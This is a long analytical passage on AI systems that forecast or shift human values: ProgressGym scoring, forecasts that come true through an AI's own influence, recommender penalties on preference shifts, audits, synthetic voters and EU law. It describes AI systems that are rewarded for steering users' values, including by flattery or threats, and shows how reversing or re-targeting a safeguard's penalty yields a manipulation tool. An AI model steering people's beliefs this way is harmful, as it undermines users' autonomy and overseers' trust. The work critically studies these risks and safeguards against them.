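The co-evolution score depends only on the values the simulated humans end up with, not on how their values changed or whether they would approve of the method. Suppose that without the AI they would reach a similarity of 0.80 with the values of later centuries. An AI that explains both sides of each question leaves them at 0.80, and one that explains only the side favoured by later centuries brings them to 0.90. The one-sided AI gets the higher score, and it would get the same score if it had brought them to 0.90 through flattery or threats.

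The experiments used this score only to evaluate the AI, but Qiu and colleagues list reinforcement learning on such a score as a future option. They note that this would require realistic synthetic data, because humanity has only one history to learn from. In practice, an AI would train on simulated humans and receive a reward for shifting their values, which is how Liu and colleagues trained a persuader against simulated listeners. Qiu and colleagues also warn that an AI could exploit a single flawed measure of progress, and suggest combining several. But if all the measures depend only on the values people end up with, combining them will still reward any method of producing those values.

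Qiu and colleagues want an AI that can "intervene in the development of human values" because they fear that AI systems without this ability could hold back moral progress once huge numbers of people use them. A popular assistant will influence its users whatever its developers intend, so some effect on human values may be unavoidable.

A later model from Google DeepMind supports this concern. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe people who adapt their values to changing circumstances while a personal assistant pulls them towards its record of their past values. For a single user in a steadily changing environment, the lag behind circumstances is

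(α + λ) / (λw)

steps of change, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast the person adapts. With the default values in the paper (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull it is 20.

But the model assumes that circumstances push values in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant anchored to past values might then protect people. An assistant trained towards an accurate forecast of future values would contribute to the erosion.

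ProgressGym's score similarly treats later values as better, so a century that brought back slavery would count as an advance on the one before it. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe their approach as value-neutral, because it does not specify in advance which direction progress takes.

### A mistaken forecast that looks better each year

Qiu and colleagues argue that the method of extending past preferences should avoid lock-in because it predicts what people's values would have been without the AI. The predictions do exclude the AI's influence in ProgressGym. In the published pseudocode for the co-evolution task, the AI learns each century's preferences from the original historical model, never from the simulated humans it has influenced. Developers of a real assistant have no such source, because once people are using the assistant, surveys of their values include its effects.

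Suppose that support for a policy stands at 60% and would stay there. A forecast wrongly puts future support at 70%, and developers train a widely used AI to reflect that figure. Each year the AI's influence closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so support after t years is

70 − 10 × 0.9ᵗ.

| Year | Support with the AI | Distance from the forecast | Support without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 10.0 pp | 60% |
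| 1 | 61.0% | 9.0 pp | 60% |
| 5 | 64.1% | 5.9 pp | 60% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 3.5 pp | 60% |
| 20 | 68.8% | 1.2 pp | 60% |

The forecast appears more accurate every year, but it is still 10 points off from what people would have thought on their own. The survey results would have been the same if support had been moving toward 70% at this pace without any AI.

Updating the forecast can make matters worse. After five years, a straight line through the survey results shows support rising by 0.8 points a year, and it reaches 72% if extended for another ten years. If the developers adopt 72% as their new target, the AI will start pushing support beyond the original, mistaken forecast.

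User satisfaction is also a poor warning sign. Tomašev and colleagues' model includes a "trust trap", in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even when both have lost touch with the person's circumstances. Users of an AI trained towards their predicted future values also come to agree with it more each year, so they have less and less reason to complain.

The rate of a tenth a year is an assumption, though Tomašev and colleagues use the same fraction per step as their default. People's experiences can also pull them back. If those experiences close a twentieth of the gap to 60% each year, in line with the model's default for w, support settles at 66.7%. Persuasion can also fade quickly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, only 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Daily use of an assistant would keep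 renewing its influence, but nobody has measured how far that moves people's values over a decade.

### Counting the same opinion twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) analysed a related loop in which an AI learns people's beliefs and repeats them back. In its model, each person collects noisy evidence about some fact and consults an AI that has learned from everybody. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The AI then learns these updated beliefs.

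Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to settle on a confident false belief. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough. A developer makes a similar mistake in the feedback example by treating the survey result of 64.1% as independent support for the forecast of 70%, when the AI aimed at that forecast produced the rise.

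The theorem is about facts, and there is only tentative evidence that anything like this happens to values. The study examined about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models from a one-year period. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards after all three model updates that the researchers could test. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In an analysis that followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Other changes at the same time could also explain the drops, and a narrower range of concepts doesn't prove that anyone's values changed.

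### Four ways to use a forecast

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight objectives that developers could give an AI when people's preferences change and the AI can influence them. All eight are flawed, because some reward influence that people may not want and others are so cautious that the AI may have to do nothing. The paper defines influence as any difference between how a person changes with the AI and how they would have changed without it.

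Using a forecast directly as the value target resembles an objective that Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts reward, which scores the AI's actions by the values people would have held at each point without the AI. Because the AI can't change those values, it gains nothing by making people easier to please. But it can still gain by changing people in ways that help satisfy those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate the life once he had it. An AI scored by his original ambition pushes him into it. Similarly, an AI scored on how well society lives up to the forecast values would gain by persuading people to adopt them. Even without that incentive, the AI can pull people towards the forecast values by expressing them in conversation, as in the feedback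 example. Later surveys of its users are then a poor way to find errors in the forecast, and developers would need to look at people the AI has not influenced.

Developers could instead treat the forecast as one input among several. One philosophical argument for this is Richard Pettigrew's view, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, that a person whose values change should give weight to their past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from the past gives the future self no weight. But if the AI helps determine who that future self will be, giving that self weight can reward the AI for creating a self that is easier to satisfy.

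The effect of the mixture also depends on whether the developers update the figure for current support. Suppose the target is halfway between that figure and the 70% forecast. If the developers update the figure every year, the AI still eventually pulls opinion to 70%, but at half the speed, with support reaching 64.0% after ten years. If they keep using the original 60%, the target stays at 65% and support never passes it. That limits the damage from a bad forecast, but it also holds people back if their values change for good reasons. The mixture makes an error easier to notice if the developers compare the inputs before combining them, because a forecast that conflicts with strong moral arguments or with what people say they want should be re-examined. Once the inputs are combined, a slower drift is harder to detect.

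A range puts less weight on any single figure. If support is forecast to be between 55% and 75%, an AI could treat every figure in that range as acceptable and have no reason to move support from 60%. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar but stricter rule. The AI may influence someone only if, under every set of values the person could come to hold, they would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This could often require the AI to do nothing, since people who disagree deeply rarely approve of the same influence.

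Training an AI towards a predicted range of opinion is safer when the range is wide. The lower end of GPT-4o's 90% interval for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2024 was 11 points above the survey figure. An AI that treated this interval as the limits of acceptable opinion would have had a reason to raise acceptance by that much. Developers could detect such an error by checking whether opinion among people who don't use the AI falls outside the range. A range wide enough to be safe would seldom fail this test, but it would give developers little guidance.

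Finally, developers could keep forecasts out of training and use them only to prompt human deliberation. A citizens' assembly might read that support is likely to rise to 70%, ask why, and decide whether the reasons are good ones. The AI then gets no reward for making the forecast come true, although publishing the figure may still shift opinion. The discussion can also expose an error, for example if the expected rise turns out to depend on a propaganda campaign that most members would reject. This is the only one of the four uses in which people routinely ask whether the predicted values are worth adopting. Its weakness is that the assembly's members share the moral blind spots of their own time, which is the problem ProgressGym was built to solve.

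In slides presenting ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues sketch an alternative based on reflection, in which AI systems would help with moral philosophy or gather people's views about how their values ought to change. They describe learning from historical data as more objective and reflection as more powerful, and suggest combining them. They also name the invention of new moral concepts as an unsolved problem. A forecast built from a fixed questionnaire can only predict how answers to its existing questions will change, so it can't anticipate moral changes that begin when somebody asks a new question, as some of the most important ones did.

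### Checking a forecast after release

One precaution developers can take, whichever use they choose, is to freeze the forecast by recording it, with its date and assumptions, before releasing any AI trained on it. This prevents the upward revision from 70% to 72% and stops anyone from quietly replacing a prediction that failed. But a frozen forecast can still come true because of the AI, as the table shows, so its accuracy among the AI's users proves little. Developers who keep training AI towards a frozen forecast also repeat its mistakes, which is a reason to give it an expiry date.

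A comparison group can reveal the influence directly. In the example, people with no exposure to the AI would still be at 60% after five years, 4.1 points below everyone else. Researchers would have to survey about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. After one year, when the difference is only 1 point, they would need about 37,000 in each. A survey of ordinary size could therefore detect the influence only after it had gone on for years.

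People who haven't been exposed to the AI may also be hard to find. Those who avoid AI differ from those who use it, and they still talk to friends and read articles that the AI has influenced. This indirect exposure would make the measured difference smaller than the true effect. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials and suggest that independent researchers could run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Developers could run a similar trial by randomly assigning consenting users either an assistant aimed at present values or one aimed at the forecast. This would measure how the choice of target affects users, but not how AI use as a whole affects them. It would also produce data on what changes people's values, which the developers would have to protect.

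The strictest precaution is never to score the AI on people's later opinions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if the AI turned him into a believer. An AI scored on his final preferences does best by converting him. This rule would prevent developers from training on the co-evolution score, but researchers could still use it to study how an AI affects simulated people. The rule would also have to cover less obvious measures, such as approval ratings from users whose values have already moved towards the AI's. But in the feedback example, support rose by 6.5 points in ten years even though nobody rewarded the AI for changing anyone's mind. Removing the reward for influence makes deliberate steering less likely, but developers would still need a comparison group to measure how much influence remains.

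## Predicting preference shifts in order to prevent them

Developers can use a comparison group to measure how far an AI system has shifted its users' opinions, but only after the shift has happened. A model that predicts such shifts could help them estimate the effect before release and train the system to avoid it. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for recommender systems, which select the videos, posts or products people see.

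### How the safeguard works

Some recommender systems show people whatever they are most likely to click on next. Others are trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period, which rewards them for changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting these changes and penalising a recommender during training for causing them.

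Their method starts with records of what a platform showed people and what they picked. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so a model estimates them, and a fixed rule called the choice model converts the estimates into predicted picks. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted picks match the real ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers run it on a simulated user. The recommender chooses a list of items, the researchers draw a pick from the model's prediction, and they add the list and the pick to the user's history before repeating the process. Averaging many such runs gives an effect forecast that treats the whole recommender as the intervention. Because earlier recommenders may already have changed people's tastes, another model uses later picks to estimate the tastes people started with.

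Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They name a few changes that they are fairly willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat departures from these as suspect. Let uₜ be a person's predicted tastes at time t under the new recommender, uₜ(safe) their tastes in the safe case, and xₜ the item they pick. The product xₜ·uₜ measures how much the item appeals to those tastes. The predicted unwanted shift is

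D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)],

and training maximises

engagement − w × D,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. If the items people pick have a total appeal of 8 to their present tastes but would have had an appeal of 3 to their tastes in the safe case, D is 5. D therefore misses any change in taste that makes no difference to the appeal of the items people pick.

The experiments used two safe cases. In one, users' tastes stay as they were at the start, and in the other, they change as they would if the platform showed random content. Each penalty effectively had a weight of one third, so the objective was the average of the items' appeal to users' present tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have under random content.

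### What the penalty achieved in simulation

The users were all simulated, because researchers can check a prediction of someone's tastes only if they know the true ones. Each user's tastes were a direction on a circle, usually close to 130° at first, and gradually moved towards the tastes the user expected the feed to satisfy. Users chose more predictably when their tastes were around 80°, and most predictably around 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement by shifting their tastes to 270°.

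The model learned from 7,500 records of ten picks each. On other records, it predicted users' next tastes almost as accurately as an exact calculation that used the true formula for how tastes change. It also roughly reproduced how tastes would drift under purely random content. It had not seen that condition in training, but half its training records came from a recommender that showed a random mix 80% of the time.

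The table shows the total appeal of the items users picked, measured by the users' true tastes. The last two recommenders trained only on the learned model of users, as a real company would probably have to do.

| Recommender | Appeal to present tastes (engagement) | Appeal to initial tastes | Appeal to tastes under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
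| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term, no penalty, trained on the model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Long-term, penalty, trained on the model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender changed users' tastes so much that they picked items that would have had no appeal to them at the start. Under random content, tastes drifted the opposite way. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe baselines, their original tastes and their tastes under random content. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but the long-term recommender lost 30% of its engagement, or 14% when it trained on the learned model. Few companies would accept either loss voluntarily.

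The learned model also made the unpenalised recommenders look safer than they were. For the one trained on the model, the estimated total for the three kinds of appeal was 7.17, but the actual total was 3.36. For its penalised counterpart, the estimate was 15.15 and the actual total was 15.52. A designer relying on the model would have known which recommender was worse but would have underestimated the difference.

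Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. Their tastes depend on beliefs about the world, so modeling them might require much more data, and more varied data. The researchers also deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation. The choice model is another weakness. People click out of curiosity or outrage as well as liking, and a wrong choice model leads to wrong estimates of taste. In the experiments, a somewhat wrong choice model did little damage, while a worse one did more. Designers would get some warning, because a wrong choice model also predicts choices less well.

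### Reversing the sign or replacing the reference

A manipulator can use the same predictor by changing only the objective. Suppose a platform can choose between four feeds, and a model predicts users' average opinion after each one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the platform, the average would be 50. For simplicity, let the unwanted shift be the distance between the predicted opinion and a reference, with a weight of 0.1.

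| Feed | Engagement | Predicted opinion | Engagement − 0.1 × distance from 50 | Engagement + 0.1 × distance from 50 | Engagement − 0.1 × distance from 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 60 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| B | 9.5 | 50 | **9.5** | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| C | 9.0 | 20 | 6.0 | **12.0** | 3.5 |
| D | 9.0 | 75 | 6.5 | 11.5 | **9.0** |

A platform interested only in engagement chooses feed A, and the safeguard changes its choice to B. If the safeguard's sign is reversed, the platform chooses C, which moves opinion furthest, in whichever direction is easiest. If the reference is instead changed from 50 to 75, the platform chooses D, which moves opinion exactly where the operator wants it. The predictions in the third column are the same in every case.

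Reversing the sign in Carroll and colleagues' formula rewards a recommender when people like items they wouldn't have liked in the safe case. Replacing the safe tastes in the formula with chosen ones rewards it when people pick what someone with those tastes would enjoy, and a long-term recommender can get more such picks by giving its users the chosen tastes.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, tested how much the choice of reward matters. The simulated users moved towards political content close to their own views and away from content far from them. When a recommender earned a point for every click, it mostly gathered users around the two existing peaks of opinion. When it earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, it drove users to both extremes. The recommender received no forecasts of users' opinions.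 It learned how to change them by trial and error, which on a real platform would mean experimenting on people.

A predictor removes the need for these experiments, and some researchers already use one for steering. In proactive recommendation, a platform picks a target item and the system leads users to it gradually, for example taking a science-fiction fan to a comedy through a series of films that are each a little funnier. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, trained such a system against a simulator built from people's past choices. Its reward includes

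log P(target | history and path) − log P(target | history),

where P is the simulator's estimate of the chance that the user accepts the target, and the path is the series of recommendations. This is the predicted shift with a plus sign. On a set of film ratings, the paths raised P about 17-fold on average, compared with 2.4-fold before reinforcement learning. When a different simulator evaluated the same paths, the increase was about 12-fold. For video games the increase fell from 3.1-fold to 1.2-fold, so much of that apparent success may have come from quirks of the first simulator. No people took part.

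This kind of steering can have harmless aims, such as helping people discover jazz. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses it to give neglected items a fairer chance, but notes that most earlier work doesn't make clear how the targets are chosen.

### Choosing what counts as a safe shift

How well the safeguard works depends on its reference. If the reference is no shift, the system is penalized when people learn something or grow out of a bad habit. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also apply their conspiracy example to a man who already believes the theories when an AI learns his preferences. An AI that serves those initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it will try to persuade him again.

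Using random content as the reference allows people to change, but random content still influences them. If 80% of the articles on a platform favour one party, about 80% of a random selection will too. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the tastes people would develop if they could see everything and fully control how their tastes changed. They offer the random feed only as a practical substitute. There is no obvious equivalent for an AI assistant, since an assistant giving random answers would be useless. The developer could instead use people without an assistant as the reference, but would then have to predict what those people would read and whom they would talk to.

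A forecast of people's future values is a particularly risky baseline for measuring preference shifts. Developers might forecast 70% support for a policy when support would have stayed at 60%. If they treat 70% as the safe case, an assistant that leaves opinion alone is penalized, while one that persuades people until support reaches 70% is not. The safeguard then encourages the assistant to steer opinion, even though nobody meant to misuse it.

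A third possibility is to use the shift that people would endorse. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its reference from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answer questions, read balanced material, question experts, discuss the issues in small groups and answer the same questions again. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models, either about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls or, in a control group, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average changes of opinion after policy conversations correlated with those in the polls, while those in the control group did not. However, the polls had brought participants' opinions closer together, and the policy conversations did not.

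This reference has a better claim to legitimacy than a random feed, because it rests on a process that people with opposing views could accept. But it is expensive and goes out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because too much had changed since the last poll. They also warn developers against training models to match the benchmark, because a model could produce the same shifts by quite different means. And where a model's influence differs from a poll's, the model may have given people better information.

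No formula can settle which reference is right. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the mathematics of the conspiracy example would also fit other stories, including one in which the influence seems welcome.

### Detectors and audits

Companies could also use predicted opinion change to monitor AI systems after release. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this on conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden aim, for instance getting the person to invest more money. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

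Existing tools for detecting manipulative language barely helped identify who had changed their mind. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the change, and only at 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the person's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. The best of them, GPT-4o, still missed the final rating by 14.3 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have missed by a little under 16 points, and the other three models did about as badly. Shen and colleagues call for audits of "belief impact", but a predictor this weak could at most pick out conversations for a person to check.

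An audit also needs a baseline, because a large change is not necessarily manipulation and some of the hidden aims were good for the user. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares people who reflected with an AI's help before a group discussion with people who did not. The AI group changed their views more during the reflection, but no more than the others by the end. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI had not steered them.

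Other audits measure belief change instead of predicting it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talked with an AI with people who read a static card, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief change to test an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. Measurement is more trustworthy than a weak prediction, but it exposes people to the influence the auditors worry about. It also can't easily show how a system would affect a whole society, so researchers use simulations for that. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which the language model Gemma 3 edits users' posts about abortion. Average opinion started out against abortion and became more favourable as more users adopted the editor, because Gemma's edits leaned in favour of it. Regulators could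 use such a simulation to detect a biased editor before its release, but the editor's owner could also use it to choose the bias.

### Whether defenders or manipulators gain more

Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that refusing to model influence does more harm than good, since AI systems will influence people anyway. Anyone who wants a particular effect can reward a system for producing it, but avoiding unwanted side effects is much harder. Sparr's polarising recommender, which needed no forecast, fits this argument. Making systems short-sighted is not a reliable alternative. A short-sighted system can still favour clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately even if it reduces trust later. In the 2022 simulations, the short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less far.

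However, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns someone's values and emotional weak points could use them to write highly persuasive messages. The evidence for this is mixed. In Shen and colleagues' study, adding people's demographic details and personality scores barely improved most models' predictions. The more immediate danger is that a manipulator could use a predictor to test thousands of strategies without anyone noticing. Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users partly because experiments on real ones are costly and risky, and a manipulator would avoid the same costs and risks by using simulations.

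Defenders also need a more accurate predictor than manipulators do. To certify that a system is safe, they have to estimate how much it will shift people's preferences and how those preferences would have changed without it. A manipulator needs only a rough ranking of the options, such as a reward model trained for persuasion provides. The learned model in the 2022 experiments was accurate enough to rank options but not to certify a system as safe. Predictors will therefore probably become useful for steering preferences before they are reliable enough to use as safeguards.

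The risk that defensive predictors could be used for steering is a reason to control access to them, but not to stop building them. Outside auditors have no good way to check what large platforms are doing. The platforms already have the click records and simulators they would need for steering, so a defensive predictor adds little to their power. The added risk comes mainly from giving a trained predictor to people who lack such data. An auditor could instead run the predictor as a service that accepts a limited number of complete systems and reports only how far each would shift preferences from a fixed reference, not in which direction. Customers then could not score individual messages or substitute their own target. A platform that runs its own predictor can change the sign or the reference in its training objective with a line of code, so the auditor would also have to inspect the objective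 the platform actually used.

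## Synthetic voters and the rules for opinion forecasters

Campaigns and companies can already buy a simple kind of opinion forecaster, the synthetic voter or consumer. A language model answers survey questions, or takes part in a simulated focus group, as if it were a person with a given age, location and party. Buyers can use the same tool to measure opinion and to choose what to tell people.

### Who sells them and what buyers do with them

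The polling company Ipsos tried out AI personas during the 2024 British general election. According to Research Live's *A new lens*, it wanted to improve its analysis of party manifestos and then became interested in undecided voters in constituencies that were too close to call. Ipsos also showed the personas campaign material, and its *Marginal Moments* reports that statements by local candidates led four out of five personas to prefer a candidate from a party they had not preferred before, while news summaries of the debates changed little. The personas favoured candidates with ties to the area. A party could have used these effect forecasts to decide what to put in its leaflets. Ipsos recommends personas mainly for early creative work, since they cannot fully reproduce how people make decisions.

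Start-ups such as Aaru sell simulated populations to companies and political clients. The British newspaper The Times models synthetic focus groups on its own audience, according to Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups*. The consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive wanted help choosing products, and *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study in which simulated shoppers rated ideas that 9,300 people had already rated in 57 surveys. The simulated ratings matched the human ones about 90% as well as a repeat of the human survey would be expected to. However, the ratings measured only how willing people said they were to buy, and the study did not check what anyone bought.

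Political users may measure opinion and choose messages in the same step. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an opinion piece for the campaign industry, Porter (2026) imagines a manager who, the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters now think. The model's answer covers which arguments worked, which groups may have moved and which message to use next. Campaigns seldom publish their research, so it is hard to tell how many worked this way in 2026.

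CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns also experimented with using AI to text real voters in the 2026 midterms, to hear from more people and sometimes to persuade them. The replies could help train a model to predict what persuades voters, much as Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on recorded conversations.

### When parties may use simulated focus groups

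*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) proposes rules for when a political party may rely on simulated focus groups. Under these rules, a party must always use people if it wants to learn how voters form and justify their views by talking to one another, because language models are too agreeable, drift out of character and leave out minority opinions. In one study the paper cites, simulated partisans from opposing camps still followed the model's default social norms, so their debates didn't resemble real ones. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that models imitate average behaviour well but are poor at reproducing outliers, who often change other people's opinions.

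If the party only wants to compare messages, Novelli and colleagues allow simulation, with requirements that depend on the cost of a mistake.

| What the party will use the result for | What the simulation needs |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas created by a prompt, or built from data about voters |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas built from data, preferably with a quick check against people |
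| Paid advertising or targeting | Personas checked against people, and live focus groups or experiments before anything runs |

They illustrate the rules with an imaginary campaign with three messages for swing voters. The simulation ranks message A first, B second and C last. Live focus groups then respond more strongly to B, and their doubts about A differ from the simulated ones. The campaign would have made a worse choice if it had used the simulation to pick the message to run instead of deciding which messages to test.

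Novelli and colleagues also worry that, because simulations are cheap, factions in a party could commission one after another until they get the result they want. Strategists who stop running live groups may also lose the skill to notice when a simulation is wrong.

These rules protect a party from bad evidence but do little to protect voters from persuasion, because they permit using simulated voters to rank messages, which is the use a propagandist would want.

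Novelli and colleagues recognise that the same tools could be used for harm without any new capability. They would forbid three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, tuning messages to keep particular groups from voting, and using simulated focus groups to improve disinformation. They admit that these bans would need enforcement. The first ban would also leave a party free to test the same attack on simulated undecided voters. None of the three covers a campaign that uses accurate but one-sided facts.

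### How accurate they are

The Pew Research Center, a non-profit that polls real people, compared synthetic samples with such polls in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). It found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

The 2026 midterm elections allowed a test of synthetic voters against results that no model could have had access to. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight created 1,000 personas for each of 14 states, matched them to the state's population, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol how each would vote. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election. The table compares those forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

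| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is an average that gives large misses extra weight. The third row is calculated from the first two, for example √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0. The synthetic voters were worse on every measure, but a difference of one winner in 14 races could easily be luck. Verasight measured both methods against preliminary returns.

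Their errors were largest among young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. One possible reason for the Republican lean is that Verasight calibrated its simulated population to the 2024 results.

A university team, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), made the opposite error in *Polling Without People*. They gave their personas biographies, memories of recent events and, in some cases, news to read, and estimated that Democrats led the national House vote by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. That 10-point gap is large, although it is measured against polls rather than the election result.

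The two detailed findings on demographic groups also conflict. Pew found that synthetic respondents exaggerated group differences, while Verasight found that they usually got the direction of the differences right but made them too small. A buyer therefore can't correct a synthetic poll with a standard adjustment. The errors depend on the model, the questions and the way the vendor builds its personas.

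Asking a language model directly how a group would answer a poll may work better than having it role-play respondents. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini what share of a group would choose each answer, using 84 political questions and 20 demographic groups. The estimated distribution was closer to the real one than role-play's in 77% of the 1,680 combinations, and each estimate took one request instead of twenty. The survey came out before the model's training data ended, so the model may have seen some of the results, but that applies to both methods.

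### What weak polling implies about ranking messages

A model that overestimates support by the same amount for every message gives inaccurate estimates but still ranks the messages correctly. In Verasight's results, removing the average lean from both methods shrinks the gap between them from 1.9 points to 0.9.

A synthetic voter that does poorly at polling may therefore still be useful to a persuader. But it may also rank messages badly, because its errors can differ between messages. A model that overestimates how well people respond to hopeful language will rank hopeful messages too high. Even after removing the average lean, Verasight's forecasts were off by about 6 points from state to state. If errors varied that much between messages, they would be much larger than the differences of 1 or 2 points that campaigns usually care about.

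Choosing different messages for different groups is harder because the model also has to predict how the groups differ. Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted experimental results somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Predictions about individuals are weaker still. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports a score of 0.29 for predicting how Serbian participants would react to social media posts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It warns that even this level of accuracy could matter, because the method needs no training data and one person could run thousands of agents.

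Turning a synthetic poll into a forecast of a message's effect takes very little work. Jonaitis and colleagues chose at random which personas would read news before answering, and the personas that read news favoured Democrats by a larger margin than those that didn't, although the estimate was very uncertain. A campaign could replace the news with its own advertisement. Only a randomised experiment on people would show whether the resulting forecast was accurate.

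### Whether current rules cover a model that only predicts

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The operator does not have to intend the distortion or the harm.

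A model that only reports its scores to campaign staff uses no technique on voters, so the ban probably doesn't apply to it. If developers build the same model into a system that chooses messages and sends them to voters, the ban could apply to the whole system. Even then, most political persuasion would remain legal, because giving people accurate information does not impair their ability to decide.

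Another part of the Act seems more relevant to synthetic focus groups. It classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to influence an election or how people vote, and imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. The category excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign. So a tool that only scores slogans would probably be exempt, but one that writes them might not be, since voters would read its output.

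Data protection law may limit some forecasters that the AI Act does not restrict. Novelli and colleagues note that building detailed simulations can require data about people's political opinions, and using that data may require their explicit consent. This mostly affects digital twins of individual voters, which a propagandist does not need if they want one message for the average voter.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is broader. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the code, harmful manipulation covers enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or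 personalised targeting.

This definition could cover a pure predictor, because a model can enable manipulation by ranking messages even if it never talks to a voter. In practice, a company might miss this risk, since the code emphasizes long interactions in which people can't detect the influence. Testing only a chatbot's conversations would reveal nothing about how well the model ranks messages. The duties also apply only to models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model does if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A small forecaster trained on persuasion experiments would fall far below that threshold.

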